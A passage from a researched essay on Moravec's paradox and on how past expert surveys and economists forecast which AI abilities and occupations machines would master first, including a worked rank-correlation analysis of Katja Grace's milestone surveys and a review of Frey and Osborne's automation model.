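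The objection works best against the popular version of the paradox, in which whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. An earlier essay, *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, concludes more mildly that human and machine difficulty are poorly aligned rather than opposite. Moravec's 1988 claim was also narrower than the popular version. He compared certain adult skills with those of a one-year-old, and noughts and crosses is not a counterexample to that comparison.

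### Closed and open problems

Narayanan's other main objection does affect the narrower claim. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that programs like those Moravec cited as successes reasoned well only in closed domains, where the rules are complete, and broke down in open ones such as law or medicine. One of Moravec's examples was STRIPS, a Stanford Research Institute program that planned a robot's actions. In one problem that Michie describes, the robot had to push a box into a particular room without ever leaving a wedge in the same room as a box. A few rules cover everything that can happen in such a problem.

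Open domains such as law also lack the quick, accurate feedback available in chess, where a program can play millions of games and find out immediately who won each one. Narayanan suggests that this lack of feedback may limit AI reasoning more than anything to do with biology. He also doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill, since it may depend on everything that animal brains learned earlier. Moravec himself had said that reasoning works only because older, unconscious knowledge supports it.

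Chess is both recent and closed, and walking through a cluttered kitchen is both ancient and open, so neither example can show whether age or openness matters more. Arguing a legal case is recent but open, so it should be easy for machines if age matters more and hard if openness does. Fitting known parts together in a fixed position uses ancient skills in a closed setting, and Stanford's arm managed it with the water pump by 1973. That one case favours openness, though assembling a single pump requires far less than the full range of human manual skill.

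### Better algorithms in the brain

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), published a year before Narayanan's essay, Ege Erdil of the research organisation Epoch AI restated the paradox in terms of algorithms, the methods by which brains and computers process information. He starts from the view that a system's performance depends on its computing power, data and algorithms. He estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations a second, about as many as one advanced AI chip, which gives a total of 10²³ to 10²⁵ over the roughly billion seconds before a person turns 30. Leading AI systems already used at least that much computation, and far more data. He reasons that if they still did some things worse than people, the brain must have better algorithms for them.

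These algorithms can't consist of detailed inherited knowledge. The human genome's roughly three billion base pairs can hold about six billion bits. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, so the genome has less than a ten-thousandth of a bit for each. Erdil concludes that evolution mainly shaped the brain's layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts. This differs from Moravec's statement in *Mind Children* that a billion years of experience is encoded in the brain, but it is compatible with Michie's explanation. Evolution may have given people an excellent way to learn to use their hands, and they then spend their childhoods practicing.

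Erdil expects the brain's advantage to be largest for skills that are old and that greatly affected survival and reproduction. Sight and movement meet both conditions. Basic communication is old, but he argues that being good at it gave little advantage while the rest of the species was bad at it. Abstract reasoning is too recent. He adds that machines can make up for worse algorithms with much more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Since language is recent and text is abundant, he finds it unsurprising that engineers built fluent chatbots before autonomous robots.

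His account also explains why people misjudge difficulty. Skills that have been optimised for a long time vary little between people, and a skill looks easy if nearly everyone has it. One mathematician can be ten times as productive as another, but nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as someone else's. One reader of the essay compared running with chess. The best runners finish a marathon in about two hours, and a walker might take nine, or 4.5 times as long. But an ordinary person given 4.5 times as long to think would still lose to the best chess players. Another reader objected that hardly anyone could become an Olympic gymnast, however much they trained. Whether movement looks like a skill that everyone shares therefore depends on which movements are compared.

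Erdil calls his picture speculative, and some of it is hard to test. Nobody can measure how strongly selection acted on communication half a million years ago, so one could easily decide after seeing how machines perform that it must have been weak. He also admits that extra time helps only if evolution had not already found the best design. His account has an advantage over the popular paradox because it sorts tasks by their history and the available data rather than by whether people find them easy. Researchers can therefore choose tasks first and check the machines' results afterwards. The account is also compatible with Narayanan's point about sampling, since Erdil says that human and machine difficulty are at best weakly related.

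### Sight, driving and housework

Vision used to be a standard example of Moravec's paradox. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, programs had to name the main object in a photograph and were allowed five guesses. A neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton failed on 15.3% of the photographs, while the next best team's program failed on 26.2%. By 2015 the best network failed on fewer than 4%, compared with about 5% for a person who had practised on the categories. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* observes that people no longer cite vision as an example.

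Machines reached this milestone in vision, an ancient ability, a year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go, a game that people invented. That counts against the prediction that perception comes last. It is consistent with Moravec's view that seeing takes a great deal of computation, because the networks needed fast graphics processors, and with Erdil's point about data, because they also needed more than a million labelled photographs. But naming objects in photographs is only part of seeing. A one-year-old who can't name any breed of dog can still see where a toy is and reach for it. The categories also included more than a hundred dog breeds, which favoured a program with a good memory for breeds.

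Driving depends heavily on sight but takes only a few simple movements. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, after more than a decade of development. In January 2026 Narayanan wrote that self-driving cars and trucks were on the roads and that the cars were already much safer than human drivers. Such comparisons show that machines can perceive a busy street well enough for daily use, but not that they can drive anywhere a person can, because the comparisons cover only the places and conditions in which companies choose to run the cars.

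Robots have also become much better at walking. In April 2025 the humanoid robot Tiangong Ultra finished a half marathon in Beijing in about two hours and forty minutes. Its average speed of nearly eight kilometres an hour is faster than people normally walk. Human helpers ran with it, and it stopped to have its batteries changed. A prepared road is also much easier than the stairs and rough ground Moravec had in mind.

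Housework had not reached a comparable stage by the start of 2026. Narayanan still listed football among the tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and treated robots that fold clothes and load dishwashers as something yet to come. Moravec himself had underestimated the difficulty of housework. In 1991 he expected the first general-purpose robots to clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients, even though they would follow fixed programs and be unable to learn. He did not expect robots to reason like people until three generations later.

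Sight, driving, walking and housework all use ancient abilities, so evolutionary age alone can't explain why machines progressed so differently on them. Housework requires handling soft, fragile and unfamiliar objects, and no record of what hands feel and do compares with the photographs and text on the internet. If missing data is the main obstacle, then once researchers collect enough of it, robots could improve as abruptly as computer vision did. Narayanan warns against assuming the paradox guarantees slow progress in robotics, since nobody who relied on it in 1988 would have predicted the sudden improvement in computer vision in 2012.

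## Expert surveys that dated one ability against another

Moravec and Brooks each ranked abilities using an argument about evolution. Survey researchers instead ask many experts to date each item on the same list, and the order comes from the median, or middle, answer for each item. Unlike a famous quotation, a survey shows how widely experts hold a view. But respondents have to name a year even for tasks they have never thought about.

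### RAND's panels

Gordon and Helmer ran a Delphi study at the RAND Corporation in 1963 and 1964 and described it in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire, including 42 RAND staff or consultants. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart and returned an average of 14 or 15 responses per round.

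The panel on scientific breakthroughs began by listing inventions that people needed and could plausibly make within 50 years. In the next round, its members estimated how likely each invention was to arrive in each of several periods. From these estimates, Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each member gave the invention an even chance of arriving. They then told the panel what most members thought, asked those who disagreed for their reasons, and shared those reasons in the last round.

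Two panels dated machine translation, and neither put it near the end. The science panel ranked automated translators fourth of 31 developments, just ahead of new organs through transplants or artificial parts, and of reliable weather forecasts. In an early round its median for weather forecasts was 1975, so it probably expected translators by about then. The automation panel considered a translator that gets the grammar right and ranked it tenth of 25. Some of the automation panel's later items also concern abilities that people have since used to measure AI:

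| Position among 25 | Development |
|---|---|
| 10 | Automatic translator with correct grammar |
| 14 | Automated interpretation of medical symptoms |
| 16 | Widespread robot services, such as refuse collection, housework and sewer inspection |
| 18 | Machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150 |
| 21 | Automated highways and cars with autopilots |

Bar-Hillel had argued in 1960 that good automatic translation was impossible, and ALPAC reported in 1966 that there was no prospect of it soon. The panels evidently disagreed with Bar-Hillel. The automation panel dated the IQ test well after translation, although the test also involves language, since the machine had to answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams, to count as understanding it. The panel apparently thought, as Turing had in 1948, that a machine could translate a language without knowing it very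 well.

Translation did come before the IQ test. In 2016, about forty years after the science panel's date, Google rebuilt its translation service around neural networks, which made the grammar much better. Language models that could read a printed question with a diagram became widely available in 2023. It is hard to say whether any of them deserves a score above 150, because the questions may have been in the training data.

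The robots are harder to place because the item combines several jobs. The panel put them between the translator and the IQ test, which is wrong whether the item is read generously or strictly. Machines that inspect sewers and vacuum floors were in common use before 2016, so if those count, robots came before the translator. If the item requires a robot that does housework in general, none exists yet, and robots will come after the IQ test.

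One of Gordon and Helmer's medians also moved by 67 years during the survey. In the second round, the science panel gave 2050 as the median year for widespread use of drugs that control personality. After Gordon and Helmer reworded the item, the median fell to 2000. After they reworded it again to exclude alcohol, it fell to 1983. The wording may not account for the whole shift, because the panel's membership had changed slightly and its members had seen each other's reasons. Gordon and Helmer suspected that much of the early disagreement came from ambiguous questions.

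The answers also converged between rounds, but this doesn't show they became more accurate. Members learned what the majority thought, and only dissenters had to defend their answers, so agreeing took less work. Gordon and Helmer warned that these were the opinions of a small group whose members were not experts on every item they dated.

### Polls of AI researchers

In 1972 Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. He asked them when a computer would show intelligence at the level of a human adult, when the field would produce significant industrial benefits, and when brain research and machine intelligence would begin to contribute to each other. He also asked about the risk that intelligent machines might eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who replied considered it negligible, and most of the others considered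 it substantial.

Michie did not ask his 67 respondents to compare one ability with another, so his poll contains no order of abilities. "Adult human level" covers all of them at once, and a respondent could have named a late year because of vision, language or anything else. Michie did predict an order himself elsewhere in the same article, where he wrote that it was much harder for a machine to go to the tobacconist and back than to the Moon and back. The Apollo guidance computer needed only a few equations to describe its surroundings, and its programmers had prepared for every likely situation. On the way to the shop, the stairs may be blocked, the front door locked or the weather wet. Michie did not ask his respondents to date the errand to the shop, so we don't know how many of them agreed with him.

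In October 1972 the newsletter of an American association of AI researchers announced a plan for a Delphi questionnaire about future events in AI (SIGART, 1972). The newsletter's editor, Stephen Coles, and three other researchers published such a study the following year, probably the same project. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) divided AI into areas and listed imagined products that might result from progress in each. The researchers asked AI experts when each product would exist as a working prototype, when it would be sold commercially, and whether its uses were possible and desirable.

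Asking for two dates was a good idea, because the order of prototypes can differ from the order of sales. Suppose experts expect a prototype household robot in 1985 and a prototype medical adviser in 1990, but think the robot will take 20 years to become cheap enough to sell and the adviser only five. The robot would have the earlier prototype but would go on sale in 2005, ten years after the adviser. If a survey asked only when machines will "be able to" do each job, respondents would have to decide whether that meant a prototype or a product on sale.

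The same issue of SIGART reported a prediction by the statistician I. J. Good, a strong chess player. He believed that once a program could beat the world chess champion, a machine intellectually superior to people in every respect would be at most five years away. He gave no dates, but his prediction placed chess almost last among mental abilities. By the newsletter's figures, the best chess program was then rated about 1500 and Bobby Fischer 2824. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but by 2002 no machine was intellectually superior to people in every respect. A Delphi study could have shown how many researchers shared Good's view by asking them to date both events.

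Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel came closer to asking about order directly. In a 2009 survey, published in 2011, they asked 21 people at a conference on general AI when AI would pass the Turing test, do the work of a third-grade schoolchild, do science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and surpass humans. Most respondents expected human-level AI within decades, but they disagreed strongly about both the dates and the order of the milestones. The order is hard to predict because a machine might do excellent physics before it can follow a playground argument, and to pass the Turing test it would have to hide any ability that no human has. The sample was small, and people who attend such a conference are likely to be more optimistic than most of their colleagues.

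Disagreement about order matters because medians can conceal it. Suppose that three experts date abilities A and B as follows:

| Expert | A | B | Which comes first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020 | 2060 | A |
| 2 | 2035 | 2030 | B |
| 3 | 2050 | 2045 | B |
| Median | 2035 | 2045 | A |

A's median date is ten years earlier than B's, although two of the three experts expect B first. A survey can show which order experts expect only if it asks each of them about both abilities and counts how many put each one first.

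### Thirty-two milestones

In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace emailed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. About a fifth of them, 352 people, replied. Her survey covered 32 AI milestones, including folding laundry, writing a school essay and proving new theorems. She asked either when a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having been reached, or how likely it was to be reached by a given year.

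Grace repeated the questions in 2022. About 740 researchers replied, only 45 of whom had also taken part in 2016. In 2023 she and her colleagues widened the survey to more conferences and received 2,778 replies, and they ran another round in late 2024. Each respondent dated only a few milestones, so most comparisons between two milestones compare answers from different people.

In 2023 the essayist Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, listed the median years from the 2016 and 2022 surveys for all 32 milestones. The earliest median in the 2016 survey was 2019, for playing poker well enough to win the World Series, followed by 2020 for the games StarCraft and Angry Birds. The four latest were for deciphering an unknown language using something like the Rosetta Stone (2036), writing a bestselling novel (2046), matching the top competitors in the Putnam mathematics contest for undergraduates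 (2051), and proving theorems worthy of a leading journal (2066).

Researchers in 2016 expected that by 2023 machines would translate as well as a fluent amateur and write a good essay for a school history class. They put only exceptional uses of language near the end, along with mathematics.

They did not follow Moravec either. They expected machines to fold laundry by about the end of 2021, before writing a school essay, and to beat the best human runners over five kilometres by 2026, decades before matching the best mathematics students. This order resembles a ranking of the tasks by how much effort they take an educated adult. Alexander describes the pattern in similar terms, with tasks that sound easy about three years away, those that sound moderately hard five to ten, and those that sound hard about fifty.

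The medians order the 32 milestones only coarsely, because many share the same date. In the 2016 survey, fifteen have a median of 2026, exactly ten years ahead. In the 2022 survey, sixteen have a median of 2027, five years ahead, and another six have 2032, ten years ahead. Respondents probably chose round numbers when they had no better estimate. For instance, the 2022 medians put laundry, poker and the Putnam contest in the same year, but few researchers are likely to have compared the three and found them equally difficult.

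### Alexander's grades

Alexander recorded when AI had reached each milestone, if it had, and warned that the grading was "hard and subjective". The 2016 panel had expected AI to reach the school essay milestone in 2023 and the poker milestone in 2019, and his table gives the same years. He counted six milestones that machines had reached before the panel's median year and six on which they were late. One of the late milestones was beating the best human players of Angry Birds, a video game in which players knock down towers with a catapult. The panel had given at least a 90% chance that AI would do this by the time Alexander graded the forecasts.

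The 2022 panel did much worse. By Alexander's count, AI had reached nine milestones by the time he wrote, all before the panel's median year. The panel had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of being reached that early. It also gave future dates for milestones that AI had already reached. The poker program Pluribus had beaten leading professionals in 2019, which three judges accepted as meeting the poker milestone, but the panel's median was 2027.

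Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do, and looked for a harder meaning in the question. Alexander tested this explanation with five milestones that the judges credited to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey closed. No AI had reached them when the experts answered, so the experts had no reason to look for a harder meaning. Their median predictions for the five ranged from four to ten years away. Many respondents worked on other parts of AI, such as computer vision or robot arms, and may not have known how good language models had become.

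The 2022 panel predicted the order of milestones as poorly as their dates. Alexander put the correlation between how soon the panel expected milestones and how soon AI reached them at about 0.1 to 0.2, depending on the method, which is barely better than a random order. The panel expected the Angry Birds milestone first, but AI had still not reached it.

The 2016 panel's dates were good, but their order was not much help in guessing which milestones AI would reach by 2023. According to the dates in his table for that panel, AI had reached 11 of the 32 milestones by then. The middle prediction was 2026 both for those 11 and for the other 21.

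Alexander suggests that respondents picked a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of working out a date. An expert who always says "six years" when a problem seems hard but not hopeless will name 2022 if asked in 2016, and 2028 if asked in 2022. If AI solves the problem in 2023, the first answer will be off by one year and the second by five, although the expert reasoned the same way both times. Alexander compared the two surveys to see how common this was. If the experts had kept to their original dates, the medians would have stayed the same, and if they had always given the same number of years, the medians would have shifted six years into the future. The typical median shifted by three years, so the experts seem to have fallen about halfway between the two patterns.

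By contrast, the median for research mathematics moved 29 years earlier, the median for the Putnam contest 24 years and the median for a bestselling novel 14. The 2016 panel had put these three milestones last, so the order changed along with the dates. The medians for all 32 milestones spanned 47 years in 2016 but only 13 in 2022.

Alexander's grades are inconsistent in places, which shows how much they depend on the judge. His table for the 2016 survey says AI could transcribe speech at a human level in 2022 and make three-dimensional models from video in 2021, but his table for the 2022 survey marks both as unreached. He writes that AI began to produce school essays the year before his article, which would be 2022, but his tables give 2023. By the printed dates, machines were late on eight of the 2016 milestones rather than six. They had reached three up to a year late and had not yet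 reached the other five.

The predicted dates also depend on how a survey combines its answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace and her colleagues' paper on the 2016 survey, gives 2026 for school essays and 2049 for a bestselling book, each three years later than Alexander's figure. This is probably because the paper averages respondents' whole probability curves, while Alexander took the median of the years they named. By the paper's figures, AI reached the school essay three years early, and the panel loses its most impressive success. Both sets of figures put the essay before the bestseller.

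### Six milestones in October 2026

Some of Alexander's grades are now out of date. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam contest, where the top human score was 90. The model might have seen those problems in training, but the following month the start-up Axiom reported computer-checked proofs for all twelve problems in the new contest, though some were finished after the students' time limit. 2025 is therefore a reasonable date for AI reaching the Putnam milestone. By that date, the 2016 panel's median was 26 years too late and the 2022 panel's was two years too late.

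Research mathematics is harder to grade. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with computer-checked proofs. According to The Next Web's report *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026), the company warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. A computer can check that a proof is valid, but mathematicians still have to judge whether the theorem is worth publishing in a leading journal. A provisional date of 2026 seems fair, though the comparison should also be made without it.

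The other three milestones appear to remain unreached. Robots have folded shirts and towels in demonstrations, but the survey question was about a machine that folds as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee. Alexander's summary, "as well as the best humans", is stricter. There is no well-documented case of a program beating the best people on new levels of Angry Birds, or of an AI-written novel reaching the *New York Times* bestseller list. Few research groups have much reason to work on Angry Birds, so the delay there may reflect a lack of interest more than difficulty.

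A rank correlation measures how well a predicted order matches the actual one, using positions rather than years. Milestones with the same year each get the average of their positions. The three unreached milestones must come fourth, fifth and sixth in some order, so each gets rank 5.

| Milestone | 2016 median (rank) | 2022 median (rank) | Reached (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | 2020 (1) | 2024 (1) | Not yet (5) |
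| Laundry | 2021.5 (2) | 2027 (3.5) | Not yet (5) |
| School essay | 2023 (3) | 2025 (2) | 2023 (1) |
| Bestselling novel | 2046 (4) | 2032 (5) | Not yet (5) |
| Putnam contest | 2051 (5) | 2027 (3.5) | 2025 (2) |
| Research mathematics | 2066 (6) | 2037 (6) | 2026, provisionally (3) |

The average rank is 3.5. The calculation multiplies each task's distance from that average in the 2016 order by its distance in the actual order. Angry Birds is 2.5 below the average in the 2016 order and 1.5 above it in the actual order, so its product is −2.5 × 1.5 = −3.75. The products for the other five, from laundry down to research mathematics, are −2.25, 1.25, 0.75, −2.25 and −1.25. The six products add up to −7.5.

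The correlation is this sum, −7.5, divided by the square root of the product of two other sums. These are the sums of the squared distances, which are 17.5 for the 2016 order and 15.5 for the actual order. The square root of 17.5 × 15.5 is about 16.5, so the correlation is about −0.46. On these six milestones, the 2016 panel's order was closer to the reverse of the actual order than to the actual order. The same calculation for the 2022 panel gives 1 divided by 16.2, or about 0.06, which means almost no relation.

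The result depends on the doubtful grade for research mathematics. If it counts as unreached, the 2016 correlation rises to about −0.14 and the 2022 correlation to about 0.36. Giving all unreached milestones the same rank affects the 2016 result less. With research mathematics still dated 2026, the 2016 panel's final correlation will be about −0.26 if machines reach the remaining three milestones in the order the panel expected, and about −0.60 if they reach them in the opposite order.

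Six milestones are too few to prove much. Two random orders of six items often have a correlation of −0.46 or lower, and chance only becomes an unlikely explanation at about 0.89 in either direction. These six also include the three latest predictions in the 2016 survey, where mistakes are easiest to notice. Alexander's figure of 0.1 to 0.2 for the whole list is better evidence about the 2022 panel, though he calculated it when most milestones were still unreached.

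### All tasks by 2061, all occupations by 2138

Grace also asked when machines would have every ability that matters for work. In one version, respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which Grace called high-level machine intelligence. The median answer in 2016 was 2061. In the other version, they estimated when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2138.

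The median forecast for when machines could do every occupation was 77 years later than the one for every task. These forecasts are inconsistent, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Machines might manage every occupation earlier, since some tasks belong to no job. Different respondents answered the two versions of the question, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But Grace assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views.

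The contradiction appeared in more than one survey. In the 2022 survey, the forecast dates were 2060 for all tasks and 2164 for all occupations, a gap of 104 years. In the 2023 survey, which Grace and her colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, both dates were more than a decade earlier, at 2047 and 2116, but they were still 69 years apart.

The order of the questions may be part of the explanation. Respondents were asked about all occupations after being asked about particular ones, such as surgeon, for which the 2016 median was 2053. Someone who has just answered 2053 for surgeons can't sensibly give an earlier year for all occupations, and will probably look for a harder job. Respondents asked about "every task" had no such list and may have pictured typical tasks, although the date depends entirely on the hardest one.

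The words "task" and "occupation" may also have affected the answers. "Task" suggests something short with a clear result, like most of the 32 milestones, while "occupation" suggests a person who deals with clients and takes responsibility when something goes wrong. Grace told respondents to consider only whether machines could do the work, but people imagining a robot surgeon may find it hard to ignore whether employers would use one. We can't tell from her results which explanation is right, because the wording and the preceding questions changed together. Alexander thinks most respondents had no settled opinion and made one up on the spot, so small differences in wording could have large effects.

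The gap of 77 years is wider than the 47 years between the earliest and latest of the 32 milestones in 2016, so it is risky to infer an order from dates that come from different kinds of question. By Alexander's figures, for example, the 2016 respondents expected machines to do every task by 2061 but to prove publishable theorems, which is one of those tasks, only by 2066. That five-year difference could easily come from the way the answers were combined. The 32 milestones are safer to compare with one another because Grace asked about all of them in the same form.

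## Forecasts of which jobs would be automated last

The surveys asked experts directly when a few occupations would be automated, but most forecasts about jobs start from a theory of which abilities are hard for machines. The forecaster then has to decide which ability limits the automation of each job. For example, a machine that only answers questions can't replace a receptionist, who also finds files and signs for parcels.

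### Simon's managers

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Newell wrote that computers were about to reach "the very core of managerial activity", a passage quoted in *The Impact of Computers on Management*. Two years later Simon wrote an essay on a question set by a book's editors, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" The essay describes the business world he expected by 1985, and *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes it at length.

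Almost thirty years before Moravec's book, Simon predicted that machines would master thinking before physical skill. He expected them to match the brain's problem solving within ten years, but wrote that "we are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs." He still thought that, well before 1985, machines would be technically able to perform every human function in an organisation.

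Simon thought economics would decide which jobs people kept, so he didn't turn this directly into an order in which jobs would be automated. Suppose a computer is 1,000 times faster than a bookkeeper at arithmetic but only 100 times faster than a stenographer at taking dictation. An hour of computer time then saves 1,000 hours of bookkeeping or 100 hours of dictation. A firm with little computer time should use it for bookkeeping, so Simon expected such firms to employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. By the same reasoning, executives might hand investment decisions to computers but keep handling employees' grievances, even if computers were faster at both.

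The argument depends on computer time being expensive. If clerks cost $2 an hour and the computer costs $500, only automating the bookkeeping saves money. If the price of the computer falls to $150, automating the dictation is worthwhile too. Comparative advantage can predict which job employers will automate first, but it doesn't stop them from automating the other once computers are cheap.

Simon also pointed out that engineers can help a machine cope with a complicated world by making it more adaptable or by simplifying its surroundings. As an illustration, Langlois compares explorers, who crossed America on foot over rough ground, with railway companies, which laid tracks. An employer who can rebuild the workplace may not need a robot with human hands or legs, so a physical job can be easier to automate than the physical skill it uses.

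A year before the essay, Simon and Newell had distinguished what computers could do from what firms would use them for. In RAND's *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), they expected that, as programmers solved the technical problems, the choice between people and computers would depend more on the economic and other consequences. Simon did not expect mass unemployment, and in Dissent's *The Automation Bogy* he criticised writers who foresaw a future without jobs.

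### Pinker's gardeners and cooks

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known forecast of this kind in *The Language Instinct* (1994). He wrote that intelligent machines would threaten the jobs of stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks would be secure for decades. He argued, in a version of Moravec's paradox, that recognising a face, lifting a pencil, walking across a room and answering a question are among the hardest engineering problems, though any four-year-old can do these things.

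Pinker counted answering questions, like walking, among the abilities that are hard to automate, which is why his list of safe jobs includes receptionists. His forecast covered ordinary human abilities in general, including conversation as well as physical work.

Pinker's inference from abilities to jobs is less secure. Stock analysts also answer questions and talk to people, so if those are the hardest things to automate, a machine can't do an analyst's whole job either. Pinker's order makes sense only if employers could do without that part of an analyst's work more easily than without a receptionist's conversation. This is plausible, but it depends on what employers need rather than on evolution.

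### Routine and non-routine work

The economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed a different dividing line in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They called a task routine if it follows explicit rules that a machine can carry out, and non-routine if people don't understand it well enough to write those rules. They also separated cognitive tasks from manual ones:

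| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive** | Calculation and record-keeping: computers replace people | Legal writing, persuading customers, managing others: computers make people more productive |
| **Manual** | Sorting and repetitive assembly: machines replace people | Cleaning and truck driving: computers make little difference |

The three economists' criterion for a "routine" task is close to the one Polanyi used at Manchester in 1949, when he argued that machines can do whatever people can specify. "Routine" in this sense doesn't mean easy or boring. Their examples of non-routine tasks included driving through city traffic, though driving is second nature to most adults, and reading the scrawled handwriting on a cheque.

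Employment in the decades before the paper fits this distinction better than it fits Pinker's forecast. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) summarises evidence that American employment grew in high-skill and low-skill jobs and fell, in relative terms, in middle-skill jobs, where much of the routine work was. The share of working hours in service occupations rose by 30% between 1980 and 2005. Pinker was right that low-paid service work would last, but during this period computers mostly helped highly educated analysts instead of replacing them.

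The distinction between routine and non-routine tasks implies that machines will take over the routine ones first, but it gives no order for the non-routine ones. The boundary between the two also moves whenever engineers find a way to automate a task without writing all its rules by hand.

*The New Division of Labor* (2004), by Levy and Murnane, discussed what people would still do better than computers. One example was a driver turning left across oncoming traffic. The driver takes in so much at once that Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering rules that would reproduce his behavior. They also expected people to keep doing work that required complex communication, such as teaching, negotiating or judging how a customer is reacting, because the meaning of what people say depends so much on context.

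In October 2010 Google announced that its self-driving cars had covered 140,000 miles on public roads, with people on board to take over if necessary. Levy and Murnane had wrongly assumed that a machine would need a written list of everything a driver knows, though they may well have been right that nobody could write one. Google's cars used laser sensors, detailed maps and programs that had learned from data. Some of this made the cars more capable, but the maps also simplified the driving task, as Simon had suggested.

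### Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent

Frey and Osborne, an economist and a machine learning researcher at Oxford, tried to replace the old boundary with one that took machine learning into account. They argued that engineers could already automate almost any task for which they had enough data, except where one of three "bottlenecks" stood in the way:

- **Perception and manipulation:** finding and handling irregular objects in cluttered places, such as homes.
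- **Creative intelligence:** producing ideas or objects that are both new and valuable. Novelty is easy for a program, but people can't state clearly enough what they value.
- **Social intelligence:** recognising emotions and responding well, as in negotiation, persuasion and care.

Frey and Osborne based their case that social intelligence was hard to automate partly on failed Turing tests. Chat programs competed each year for the Loebner Prize, and none of the sophisticated ones had convinced the judges that it was human. Frey and Osborne attributed this largely to common-sense knowledge that people find hard to articulate, which was also the core of Bar-Hillel's argument about translation. They didn't list language as a separate bottleneck, but the programs' failure at conversation was part of why they expected jobs that depend on dealing with people to last.

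They then used the bottlenecks to score occupations. The American government's O\*NET database rates the skills each occupation requires, and they chose nine ratings that seemed to measure the bottlenecks. Three concerned perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces. Two concerned creativity: originality and knowledge of the fine arts. The other four were social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others.

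With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand, choosing the ones they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 if they thought existing technology could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. They used these labels to train a program called a Gaussian process classifier, which gives each occupation a hidden automatability score, *f*, and assumes that occupations with similar ratings have similar scores. It converts the score into a probability with the formula

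P = 1 / (1 + e^−*f*)

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 3 gives about 0.95, and a score of −3 gives about 0.05. The classifier calculated a probability for each of the 702 occupations in the data, which covered about 138 million jobs. Occupations with a probability above 0.7 accounted for 47% of those jobs, or about 65 million. Another 19% of jobs were at medium risk, and 33% were at low risk, with a probability below 0.3.

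To test the method, the researchers repeatedly trained the classifier on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the other half. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, the classifier scored the first higher about 89% of the time. That's a good result, but it shows only that the researchers' opinions were consistently related to the nine ratings. If they were wrong about which abilities were hard to automate, the classifier would have reproduced the mistake just as accurately.

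In slides for a talk, Osborne listed some of the labels beside the final probabilities. The researchers had labelled waiters and waitresses 0, but the classifier gave them 0.94. Frey and Osborne accepted that their labels could be wrong and meant the classifier to correct mistakes. But they had labelled only the occupations they were most confident about, so the label may have been right, and the nine ratings may have missed something that makes waiters hard to replace.

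### How the bottlenecks determined the ranking

The classifier knew nothing about an occupation except its nine ratings. If two occupations had the same ratings, it gave them the same probability, even if one involved writing reports all day and the other didn't. The choice of bottlenecks therefore largely settled the kind of job that could come last. The average ratings in each group, on a scale from 0 to 100, show which bottlenecks mattered most:

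| Rating | Low-risk jobs | Medium-risk jobs | High-risk jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 51 | 35 | 32 |
| Social perceptiveness | 51 | 41 | 37 |
| Persuasion | 48 | 35 | 32 |
| Finger dexterity | 36 | 39 | 40 |
| Manual dexterity | 22 | 34 | 36 |

Jobs at low risk required more originality and social skill than the others but less dexterity, even though Frey and Osborne considered dexterity a bottleneck to automation. Many manual jobs need little originality or persuasion, and Frey and Osborne thought factories and warehouses could often avoid the need for human dexterity. They gave the example of Kiva Systems, whose warehouse robots navigated by bar codes on the floor.

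Frey and Osborne's forecast nearly reversed Pinker's order. They described a first wave of automation in transport, office support and production, followed by a slowdown while engineers worked on perception and manipulation. Jobs that depended on creative and social intelligence would be automated in a second wave. They ranked managers, scientists, artists and most teachers among the safest.

The predicted slowdown depends partly on how the medium scores are interpreted. The classifier was set up to return a probability of about 50% for any occupation unlike all the labelled ones, so a medium score can mean either that a job is moderately hard to automate or that the classifier had no similar job to learn from.

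A high probability doesn't mean an early date. Someone can be 95% sure that machines will take over one job within twenty years and only 60% sure that they will ever take over another, yet expect the second to happen next year if it happens at all. Frey and Osborne nevertheless suggested reading their probabilities as "a rough timeline". Their paper gave the horizon as an unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two, while Osborne's slides gave it as 2030. The paper did not try to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate, so it doesn't support the common reading of its 47% figure as a forecast of the share of workers who would lose their jobs.

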